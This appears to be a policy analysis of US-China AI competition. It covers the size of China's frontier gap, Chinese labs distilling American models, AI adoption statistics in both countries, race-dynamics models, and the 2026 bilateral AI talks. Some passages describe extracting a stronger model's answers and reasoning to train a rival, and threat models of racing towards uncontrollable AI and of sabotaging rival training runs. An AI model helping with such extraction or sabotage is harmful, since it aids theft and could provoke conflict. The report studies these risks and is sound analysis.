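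The best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind in mid-2026, and further behind in hacking. K3's ranking in July may overstate its position at the end of the year, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6. These estimates also leave out unreleased models, like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI were testing when they found the weaknesses in encryption.

The gap is this small even though Chinese companies have much less compute, so scarcity has slowed them without forcing them out of frontier research. But the model that did the most to narrow the gap apparently depended on American chips, so the small gap doesn't show that Chinese companies can do without them.

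### How much comes from distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, and on the reasoning when that is available. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error behind those answers, so the second developer needs less compute to reach a similar standard.

Constantin reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. After Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta.

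Brookings gives two reasons for Chan's view that distillation is only part of the explanation. The technique has limits, and Chinese companies publish technical reports describing innovations that American AI leaders recognise as real. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled", which is also consistent with Moonshot having done much of the work itself.

Distillation seems to be important to Chinese labs, because better safeguards against it reportedly slowed two of them in late 2026. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, and one of Reuters' sources said the safeguards were partly to blame for the delay. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

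The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor hacking results. That would make sense, because American companies try to stop their public models from writing attacks, and a model trained on those models' answers can't learn attacks that the answers don't contain. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking than into mathematics or ordinary programming, which more customers will pay for.

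It would help to separate what Chinese companies can do by themselves from what they get from America, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. What they get from America includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models with research. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may have a large effect and American companies can do something about it.

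The next few Chinese releases should provide limited further evidence. The safeguards improved only shortly before the new rule on overseas compute took effect, so either change could explain a late or disappointing Kimi K4. If K4 appears on time and is still about six months behind, distillation and rented chips probably mattered less than many Americans think.

### The government and the companies

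Choice explains the government's behaviour better than scarcity does. Chinese ministries were promoting practical uses of AI when they thought computing power was plentiful, and Beijing turned down some American chips when it could have had more. American export controls may still have made the policy more urgent. The 2022 opinions had no numerical targets, while the AI+ Opinions, issued after almost three years of restrictions, called for 70% adoption by 2027 and for breakthroughs in chips.

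Scarcity explains the companies' behavior better. Moonshot rented chips abroad, and Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters despite having fewer chips than its American rivals. When that model fell behind schedule, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters but, the company says, performs like a model with 2 or 3 trillion. Z.ai seems to want to build very large models and to rely on efficiency when it can't. Scarcity may also explain some of the interest in robots as a route to AGI. If chips were plentiful, companies would still have reasons to save compute, since customers like low prices, but they would probably use much of the saved compute for training.

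If Washington tightens the controls, Chinese companies will probably release frontier models less often, try harder to distil American ones, and buy more Chinese chips. The government would have little reason to abandon AI+, because factories can keep using existing models. But adoption would eventually suffer too. Running AI agents that book trains and fill in forms for hundreds of millions of people also takes many chips, and companies would have to divide a smaller supply between serving those users and training new models.

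If Washington loosens the controls, Chinese companies will want to buy as many chips as they can and train larger models, which would reduce their lag. The H200 case suggests that Beijing would let them buy only some of the chips they want, to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's would probably make more difference than looser American controls, because Beijing would then have no reason to limit how many chips its companies buy.

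## Which country is spreading AI faster

The argument that diffusion matters most favours China only if China is adopting AI faster than the United States. Ding's older measures favoured America, but they predate ChatGPT, and the figures from 2026 are mixed. China has far more people using AI and many more robots in its factories. Which country leads among ordinary firms depends heavily on which two figures an analyst compares, because no survey uses the same question for firms in both countries.

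### Seventy per cent of what?

The State Council never defined its 70% and 90% targets for AI use, and the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney found no guidance on how officials would measure them. Sheehan asked several people, including some Chinese people with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the targets covered only the six AI+ fields or the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text wasn't clear. He still thought the targets were "wildly optimistic, borderline impossible".

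Estimates of AI adoption in China published in late 2026 range from a little over 30% to above 80%, depending on how adoption is defined. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported on 1 December that AI's penetration rate in "key industries" was above 80%, according to data from the NDRC, the planning agency in charge of AI+. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported on 28 November that 40.3% of Chinese enterprises used AI agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024, according to a survey by Shaqiu, a Chinese research organisation. In September, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which compiles the country's internet statistics, put AI adoption among larger manufacturers at a little over 30%, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

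All three figures could be correct. The NDRC might be counting only the largest companies, or any industry segment where somebody uses AI. A steelmaker with one AI camera for detecting cracks would then count in full, even if the rest of its staff had never used AI. But 80% can hardly be the share of ordinary firms using AI, unless the NDRC leaves manufacturing out of its key industries. That would be strange, because it lists manufacturing first among the fields for its national AI pilot bases.

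If the NDRC's figure measured the same thing as the target, China would have met its 2027 goal a year early. Officials have an incentive to choose whichever definition gives the highest number. The target may work well as a way to motivate local officials, but it doesn't help compare China with other countries.

American figures also change with the definition. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms are much more likely to use AI. However, the Census Bureau publishes its questions and sampling method, so outsiders can tell what each number measures.

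### Firms

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the programmer Simon Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The bureau splits a panel of 1.2 million businesses into groups of about 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. It asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks.

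Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded companies that used it only for marketing or payroll. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, and at least part of that increase came from the new wording. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", the administration's new name for AI.

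*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that AI use among all American employers rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, just before the name changed. It stood at 25.0% on 1 November. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that the new name didn't confuse many people.

Other American sources give much higher numbers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census Bureau's figure for that month. The data appear to come from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, and its customers are probably more comfortable with new software than the average business.

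| Country and date | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, November 2026 | Sample of all employers | Any AI, in any function, in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| US, October 2026 | Employers with 250 or more staff | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% |
| US, September 2026 | Probably Ramp's customers | Paying for an AI product or service | Over 50% |
| China, first half of 2026 | "Enterprises", sample not stated | Using AI agents | 40.3% |
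| China, June 2026 | Manufacturers above an official size threshold | Having adopted AI | Over 30% |
| China, late 2026 | "Key industries", not defined | "Penetration" | Over 80% |

China has a large lead if its 40.3% is compared with America's 25.0%. The true lead could be even larger, since the Chinese figure covers only agents and the American one covers every kind of AI. But a research organisation that surveys companies about agents may well reach mostly large ones. If so, the fairer comparison is with large American firms, whose 40.7% is almost the same as the Chinese figure.

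CNNIC's figure for manufacturers also suggests a smaller gap. It covers only those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), which excludes small workshops. Among American firms with 20 to 249 employees, 24% to 34% use AI, depending on size. The larger Chinese manufacturers therefore seem to use AI at about the same rate as mid-sized American firms, although the American figures also include businesses such as restaurants and law offices.

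Shaqiu's results suggest that China is moving faster. Agent use rose by 23 percentage points in about 18 months, while AI use in the Census Bureau's survey rose by about 8 points in just under a year. If Shaqiu surveyed similar firms both times, that would make China's pace roughly twice America's. Xinhua, a state news agency, also has little reason to publicise a disappointing survey.

American growth has been steadier and easier to predict. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), in the winter and spring between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. By November, the share using it was slightly higher than expected.

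### Individual users

CNNIC counted more than 700 million generative AI users in China in the first half of 2026 and put the adoption rate above 50%. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the rate seems to be a share of the whole population. As a share of the country's 1.1 billion internet users, it would be over 60%.

A separate count of app use gives a somewhat lower figure. The data firm Analysys found that 577 million people use AI apps on their phones each month, more than half of China's mobile internet users, according to *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명* (김, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper.

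Microsoft is the only source here that applies one method to both countries, and it puts America well ahead. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 28.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, compared with 16.3% of people in China. The American share also grew faster, rising 2.1 points in six months while China's rose 0.9. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the American share at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that it reached 33.0% in the second quarter, though the United States still ranked only 21st in the world.

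Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft mainly observes Windows desktops and tablets, then scales up its numbers to cover phones. It counts visits to 19 named AI tools, which include DeepSeek but not Doubao, ByteDance's very popular chatbot. Its coverage of parts of China is also limited. Microsoft's estimate implies roughly 160 million Chinese users in late 2025. Analysys found more than three times as many on phones alone the following summer, and growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

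Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek has 89% of the Chinese market is probably so high because it leaves out tools that Microsoft doesn't track. Anthropic also publishes data on use by country, but it doesn't offer Claude in China, so its data miss most Chinese use. Any ranking based on either company's data will favour countries where people use American products.

American surveys suggest that Microsoft's figure for the United States is low too. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people in one national survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, described in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Adults could answer yes because of someone else's use, so the share who had used AI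 themselves was lower. But that survey is a year and a half old, and use has grown since.

The share of people using AI is therefore probably similar in the two countries, and they may also use it for similar things. In CNNIC's survey, 36% of Chinese users had it write work summaries, minutes or presentations. In the household survey, 21% of American adults reported using AI as an assistant for work, or about 37% of those who reported any use. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that many users in both countries use AI for work.

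### Factories and robots

China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 295,000 new robots installed in Chinese factories in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined. American factories installed about 34,000. China has many more factory workers, but it also had more robots per worker in 2023, with 470 per 10,000 manufacturing employees against 295 in the United States.

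Most of these machines weld, lift or paint by repeating fixed movements, and many use no AI of the kind either government's plan describes. The numbers are still relevant because a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers to maintain them can add AI more easily than one that doesn't. CNNIC expects Chinese companies to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. That shows manufacturing capacity, but not how many of the robots will do useful work after they are sold.

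### Having a tool and depending on it

A company can quickly adopt a chatbot and change almost nothing about how it works. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese state-owned firms and local governments rushed to install its models. A few months later, Ding's newsletter ChinAI described this adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow", a phrase Sheehan quotes. Many of these organisations would presumably count as users by CNNIC's or Shaqiu's measure.

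American adoption can be just as shallow. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Their answers date from early 2026 or before, so they don't reflect most of that year's improvement in agents.

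Some Chinese companies now use AI agents for much more than answering questions. At a factory in Nanjing, the telecoms company ZTE uses more than 80 agents to decide which boxes to send where on the production line. At night, one of them has the materials for the next day's orders moved closer to the line. ZTE says the distance travelled to collect materials has fallen from over 400 kilometres a month to about 160. At the dairy company Mengniu, an employee with no programming background built an agent that helps diagnose sick cows. The company says it has cut the time per case from about a day and a half to two hours.

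Both examples come from the companies themselves, through Xinhua, and a firm whose agents had failed would be unlikely to volunteer for the article. Still, the examples show what deep use looks like. ZTE changed how its warehouse runs, which is the kind of change Ding thinks eventually raises productivity. It also measured the result in kilometres, which is more informative than a penetration rate.

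One set of figures suggests such cases are still rare in China. According to TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026), a Chinese assessment of computing power counted 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026, out of 79.4 million worldwide. China therefore had about 6% of the world's active agents, though it had about 17% of the world's people. If 40% of Chinese enterprises really use agents, most of them must use very few. The assessment projects that China's share will rise only to about 9% by 2030. It doesn't give an American total, and "active agent" is a loose term, so this is only suggestive evidence of an American lead.

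Evidence on financial returns doesn't favour either country. In a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24% reported a return on investment across several uses of AI. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-backed institute, attributes the problem to agents being unreliable on long tasks, so companies don't trust them with their core business. Better frontier models might fix this, so solving part of China's adoption problem could depend on progress at the frontier.

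### Sheehan's two cases

In September 2025, Sheehan set out the cases for and against AI+. The case against begins with local governments, which had lost much of their income from land sales. He described some as so short of money that they had stopped paying employees and contractors, or had invented fines and back taxes for local businesses. Such governments may be unable to pay for the pilot projects they announce.

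Private investment was low as well. Investors made 974 deals with Chinese AI companies in 2021 and 510 in 2024, when the deals were worth $8.6 billion. By early September 2025 they had made another 507, worth $5.7 billion, while AI companies outside China had raised around $100 billion that year. Sheehan thought erratic policies between 2018 and 2023 had also made investors reluctant to follow the state into the next industry it favoured. Besides, AI is hard to fit into an existing business, and the state-owned firms that Beijing can most easily order to try are not known for their technical talent.

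The case for AI+ starts with the places that are less short of money. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangdong are better off than most, and they also have China's AI and hardware companies. These places could work out the problems first and let private firms copy whatever proved profitable. Officials elsewhere would at least have political permission to experiment, which costs nothing to grant.

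Sheehan thought the provisions on data might matter more. The State Council asked for copyright rules "suitable for AI development", which could encourage judges to let companies train models on copyrighted work. It also wanted to open up publicly funded copyrighted material, including much academic research. The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, could turn government data into shared datasets. The AI+ policy on energy mentions data 33 times.

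He was least sure about AI for science, although he thought it might be the most important part. A signal from Beijing could help a lot if university rules are keeping scientists from using AI, but it would help very little if the limit is what the models can do.

Sheehan leaned towards the case against. He expected a document like this to have most of its effect in the two years after its release, when money and confidence were low.

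Newer data undercuts Sheehan's argument about investment. CNNIC counted 1,255 investment deals in Chinese AI in the first half of 2026, worth about 250 billion yuan ($37.3 billion), which is 82% more money than in the whole of 2025. The $37.3 billion is not directly comparable with Sheehan's $8.6 billion. CNNIC's total for 2025 works out at about $20 billion and 1,600 deals, far above the pace in his data, so the two sources must count different things unless investment surged in the last four months of that year. But CNNIC's own series shows a strong recovery, and it ends before DeepSeek's huge funding round.

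The recovery may not have reached the companies Sheehan was worried about. The average deal in CNNIC's count more than doubled, from about 85 million yuan in 2025 to about 200 million. That would be consistent with investors putting very large sums into a few model developers and robot makers, and less into small firms that install AI in paper mills. Venture capital also doesn't help a poor county pay for a pilot project. A city with little cash to hand out might choose an incentive like Chongqing's, which counts state firms' AI spending as profit.

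Integration has become easier, as the Mengniu employee's cattle tool suggests. Xinhua credits better Chinese models, along with new workplace products from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. But Sheehan had already said that cheaper integration could make China succeed regardless of the policy. Shaqiu's survey also measures the rise in adoption from the end of 2024, eight months before the AI+ Opinions came out, so some of that rise can't be due to them. Sheehan looks too pessimistic about Chinese adoption, though his two years run until August 2027, and he may still be right that AI+ isn't the main cause of it.

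### Chinese models in other countries

Chinese developers have spread their models abroad faster than many Americans expected, partly by giving them away. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American services face restrictions, and that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Relatively few people in North America and Europe use DeepSeek as a chatbot.

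In a joint investigation published in November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used across the American economy" and that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They attributed the models' popularity to price, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them, and conceded that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

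IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The third company in the investigation was Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

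Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Surveys of what businesses spend on AI, like the one based on Ramp's data, would therefore miss their use of these models. Downloads, in which Chinese models lead, are also a poor measure of use. Airbnb might download a model once and use it millions of times, while a faulty script could download it a thousand times and never run it.

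OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account, measures actual use. In July 2026 its six most-used models were all Chinese, made by Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai. But its customers are people who shop around for models, and its data leave out the much larger number who use ChatGPT directly or buy from Anthropic.

The chairmen call the free models a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compare them to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. That is longer than it would take if models were interchangeable, but far quicker than replacing a telephone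 network. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

The chairmen believe China has started trying to make money from its free models. If so, the money will have to come from customers other than Airbnb and DoorDash.

### Who leads on each measure

| Measure | Who leads | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people using AI | China | Very sure: it has about twice as many users as America has people |
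| Share of people using AI | Too close to call | Unsure: Microsoft gives America a clear lead but misses much Chinese use |
| Share of firms using AI | China, possibly | Unsure: the Chinese survey's sample is unclear, and large American firms are about level with it |
| Recent growth among firms | China, probably | Fairly unsure, for the same reason |
| Industrial robots | China | Very sure, though many of the robots use little AI |
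| Depth of use | America, possibly | Very unsure: the main evidence is a loose count of agents |
| Financial returns | Nobody knows | No survey compares the two countries |
| Open-weight models abroad | China | Fairly sure, though nobody can count most of the use |
| Revenue from AI models | America | Fairly sure |

China leads where a government or a large manufacturer can buy the equipment, and where an app is free. Ding already thought China was good at both. He doubted that ordinary Chinese firms would pay for technology and reorganise around it, and the evidence is weakest on that point. We would learn more from putting the Census Bureau's question to a random sample of Chinese firms than from another report of progress towards 90%.

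## What the two approaches mean for a race to AGI

In *race dynamics*, each side believes the other is racing, so both move faster and accept more risk. In AI, the main worry is that a company or country will train a very powerful system before anyone knows how to control it, because a rival might otherwise get there first. The pressure between the United States and China should be lower if only one of them is trying to reach AGI first, and lower still if both know that.

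### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses an amount of safety work, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

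Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it expects to score *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety work. If it instead overtakes by cutting its own safety work to just under *s* − Δ, it expects to score roughly *s* − Δ. The second team will therefore stay behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, so the leader can do at most Δ/*e* of safety work without being overtaken.

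With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50%. So the race gets safer if the leader is further ahead, or if the teams mind losing to each other less.

The summary of *Racing to the precipice* adds that extra teams can increase the danger and that, surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities does too. A team that learns it is behind knows it can win only by skipping safety work, and a leader that knows this will also skip some. This conflicts with diplomats' usual assumption that openness calms a rival. But the effect depends on what is shared, and a country can tell a rival how to test models for dangerous abilities without revealing how good its own next model is.

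In the model, every team wants to be first. A government that only wants AI in its clinics and steelworks is not one of the teams, so under that assumption it adds nothing to the pressure. But Sacks counted five American companies at the frontier in 2025, each of which is a team. Even if China dropped out, they would still have reason to cut corners to beat one another.

### Is the United States racing alone?

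Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who argue that China is not racing to AGI, write in The Wire China that the winner-takes-all story makes global cooperation on safety harder and has led Americans to miss chances to cooperate. In February 2025, Chinese scientists and policy experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and it proposed working together to prevent serious risks. But the international network of safety institutes included no Chinese institutions, and the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington cared more about winning than about safety.

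Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had made a more general version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that talk of a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it can start one. If Chinese officials read in the Action Plan that America wants "global dominance" in AI, and then see it restrict their supply of chips, they might decide that the Americans know something about AGI that they don't, and begin a national programme of their own. American officials would then take that programme as proof that they had been right about China.

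Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) similarly argues that playing up China's progress at the frontier has prevented an informed debate about what China wants. It suggests that China may be running on a different track, "with the finish line further south", meaning in the developing countries where it hopes to spread its AI.

The claim that China is not racing to AGI was harder to defend at the end of 2026 than in 2025. Moonshot and Zhipu are trying to build frontier models, and a Party journal has discussed an intelligence explosion. But the Chinese government still has no known AGI programme with a budget and a deadline, so to the extent that Washington is racing, the race between the two governments looks one-sided.

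There is less evidence that American talk of a race pushes China towards AGI. Liang Wenfeng had his own reasons for wanting to build it, and Chen Yixin, the security minister, was worried about the hacking abilities of particular American models. If Beijing is worried about what American companies build, it would not be much reassured if American officials stopped using the word "race".

### The case for securing a lead first

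Many Americans reply that China's aims could change within months, while power stations, chip factories and a skilled research team take years to build. A government that waited for proof that China was racing might find out too late to respond. China's Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, which shows that the country's official aims can change, though they have not changed very much.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more immediate reason for American labs to keep their lead. He said it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

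Armstrong et al.'s formula partly supports this reply, because the leader can do more safety work when its lead, Δ, is larger. But a larger lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety. America's lead over China won't make anyone safer if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use it up by racing one another.

A country can also lengthen its lead without speeding up. Better safeguards against theft and distillation would make American models harder for others to copy. Such protection seems the best way to act on the worry about China's future aims, because it does little harm if the worry turns out to be wrong. Export controls also slow a rival down, but they are more provocative because they restrict what Chinese hospitals and car makers can buy as well as what DeepSeek can train.

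Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, Washington should have some warning before China could match American compute, and less need to race just because China might try.

### A worked example

A simple example shows why the two sides of this argument fail to address each other's points. The United States can either race to AGI or pace itself by developing AI only as fast as it can make it safe. China can either race or only deploy the AI it has. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

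| | China races | China only deploys |
|---|---|---|
| United States races | −2 | 1 |
| United States paces itself | −6 | 4 |

The worst outcome for the United States is to pace itself while China races, and the best is for neither to race. If *p* is the chance that China races, racing is worth −2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 − 3*p*, to the United States on average. Pacing is worth −6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 10*p*. Racing is therefore better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

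If *p* is 0.3, racing is worth 0.1 and pacing is worth 1, so the United States should pace itself. Now suppose that American racing alarms China and raises *p* to 0.6. Racing is then worth −0.8, which is 1.8 less than the United States would have gained by pacing and keeping *p* at 0.3.

American officials may not notice the mistake. After the race has begun, they correctly estimate a 60% chance that China is racing, but part of that 60% comes from their own earlier decision to race. At 60%, pacing is worth −2 and racing is worth −0.8, so racing looks like the right choice. Going back to pacing would indeed be worse if China's chance of racing stayed at 60%.

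A government that saw this in advance would apply a stricter test. If racing would raise *p* to 0.6, it is worth doing only when *p* would otherwise be above 0.48. If American racing made it certain that China would race, the threshold would be 0.6. So someone who is already fairly sure that China will race can accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about provocation and still want America to race.

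The example assumes that pacing does not tempt China. If Chinese companies saw an American slowdown as a chance to catch up, *p* might rise to 0.5 when the United States paced itself and stay at 0.3 when it raced. Pacing would then be worth −1 and racing 0.1. The two sides therefore disagree about both what China wants now and how it would react, and there is much less evidence about how it would react.

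The example also treats each country as one person who decides once, but American companies decide how fast to train their models, and they can change course every few months. It leaves out agreements, spying, any way to check what the other side is doing, and China's own payoffs. The value of −2 for both countries racing is especially open to dispute. Someone who thinks such a race would probably end in humans losing control of AI would put it far lower, perhaps as low as the −6 for losing, and would then have almost no reason to race at any value of *p*.

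### Sabotage as a deterrent

China also has a third choice that the example leaves out, which is to stop the Americans. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence around this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, five months before Schmidt criticised Silicon Valley's obsession with AGI. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one country made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would fear either domination or a loss of control that harmed everyone, and would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying, move on to cyberattacks that covertly ruined a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expected this would not make the bid.

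Hendrycks and his co-authors used this to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which rivals could see coming and would not simply accept. They also wanted governments to make the threat more stable, for example by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

The theory applies whether or not China is racing, because a country that cared only about putting AI in its factories would still have a strong reason to prevent a rival's superintelligence. In the worked example, the threat of sabotage would lower the value of racing against a China that only deploys AI. If that value fell from 1 to −1, racing would be worthwhile only when *p* was above 5/9, or about 56%.

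However, deterrence works only if each country can see what the other is doing. A nuclear test is hard to hide, but a data centre may look the same from outside after an AI has begun to do most of a company's research. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much research had sped up there. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so its government might attack too late or attack a harmless project. It is also unclear how much AI-driven research would trigger an attack, since companies already use AI to improve AI without being attacked.

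Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. If a Chinese missile destroyed an American data centre, the president would be under enormous pressure to retaliate. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to provoke retaliation, but they may delay a project by only weeks. The theory gives a good reason to doubt that the United States could win a race without Chinese interference, but a much weaker reason to expect that fear of sabotage would keep both countries from racing.

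### A race to deploy

A contest over using AI should put less pressure on each side than a contest to invent superintelligence, because there is no single moment of victory and the country that comes second still gets better hospitals and cheaper cars. A company that spends another month testing a product loses a month of sales and may lose some customers to a competitor, but it doesn't lose everything. The winner-takes-all assumption in the 2013 model does not hold here, and neither does most of the case for sabotage.

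The remaining pressure falls on many more people. In a Chinese city that has promised to meet the AI+ targets early, as Chongqing has, a hospital director may install a diagnostic tool before anyone has tested it on local patients. The Action Plan's "try-first" culture could have the same result, though American hospitals have more reason to fear a lawsuit. Most mistakes of this kind are small and correctable. An AI agent with access to a power grid or a bank's payment system could make larger mistakes that are harder to correct, and a rush to deploy would give more agents this kind of access.

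Open-weight models make mistakes harder to undo. If Anthropic discovers that people are using Claude to write attacks, it can change its safeguards for every user the same day. If Moonshot made the same discovery about a model that thousands of companies had already downloaded, it could publish a safer version but could not delete the old one. Anyone with modest skill can also retrain an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards.

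The release of open models matters more as the models improve. Kimi K3 was poor at hacking, so the harm from publishing it was probably limited. But if Chinese developers keep publishing models that are four to eight months behind the frontier, most abilities that American companies hold back will soon be available in models that anyone can download for free. Delaying an American release would then give the rest of the world little more than a few months to prepare. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open models among the issues the two governments need to settle, along with chip controls and China's access to American models.

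Both countries also want foreign customers. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had sought talks on AI because it feared losing ground.

Buyers should gain from this competition, since each side has a reason to offer low prices and easy loans. Safety may suffer, because a government trying to sell AI to Kenya or Indonesia will be reluctant to announce that the same system has just failed at home. That reluctance works against any agreement to report accidents.

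### The talks of 2026

The two governments spent much of 2026 discussing a way to report such accidents. Their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had suffered from mismatched delegations. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. They did not hold another AI dialogue until the autumn of 2026, the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted when the plan for talks became public.

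Trump and Xi had agreed to the new talks in Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May and said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. At that meeting, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

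On 24 September, the day he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post, in which he added that this was China's position too. At the meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so Trump may have been wrong about China's position.

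The official American record, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

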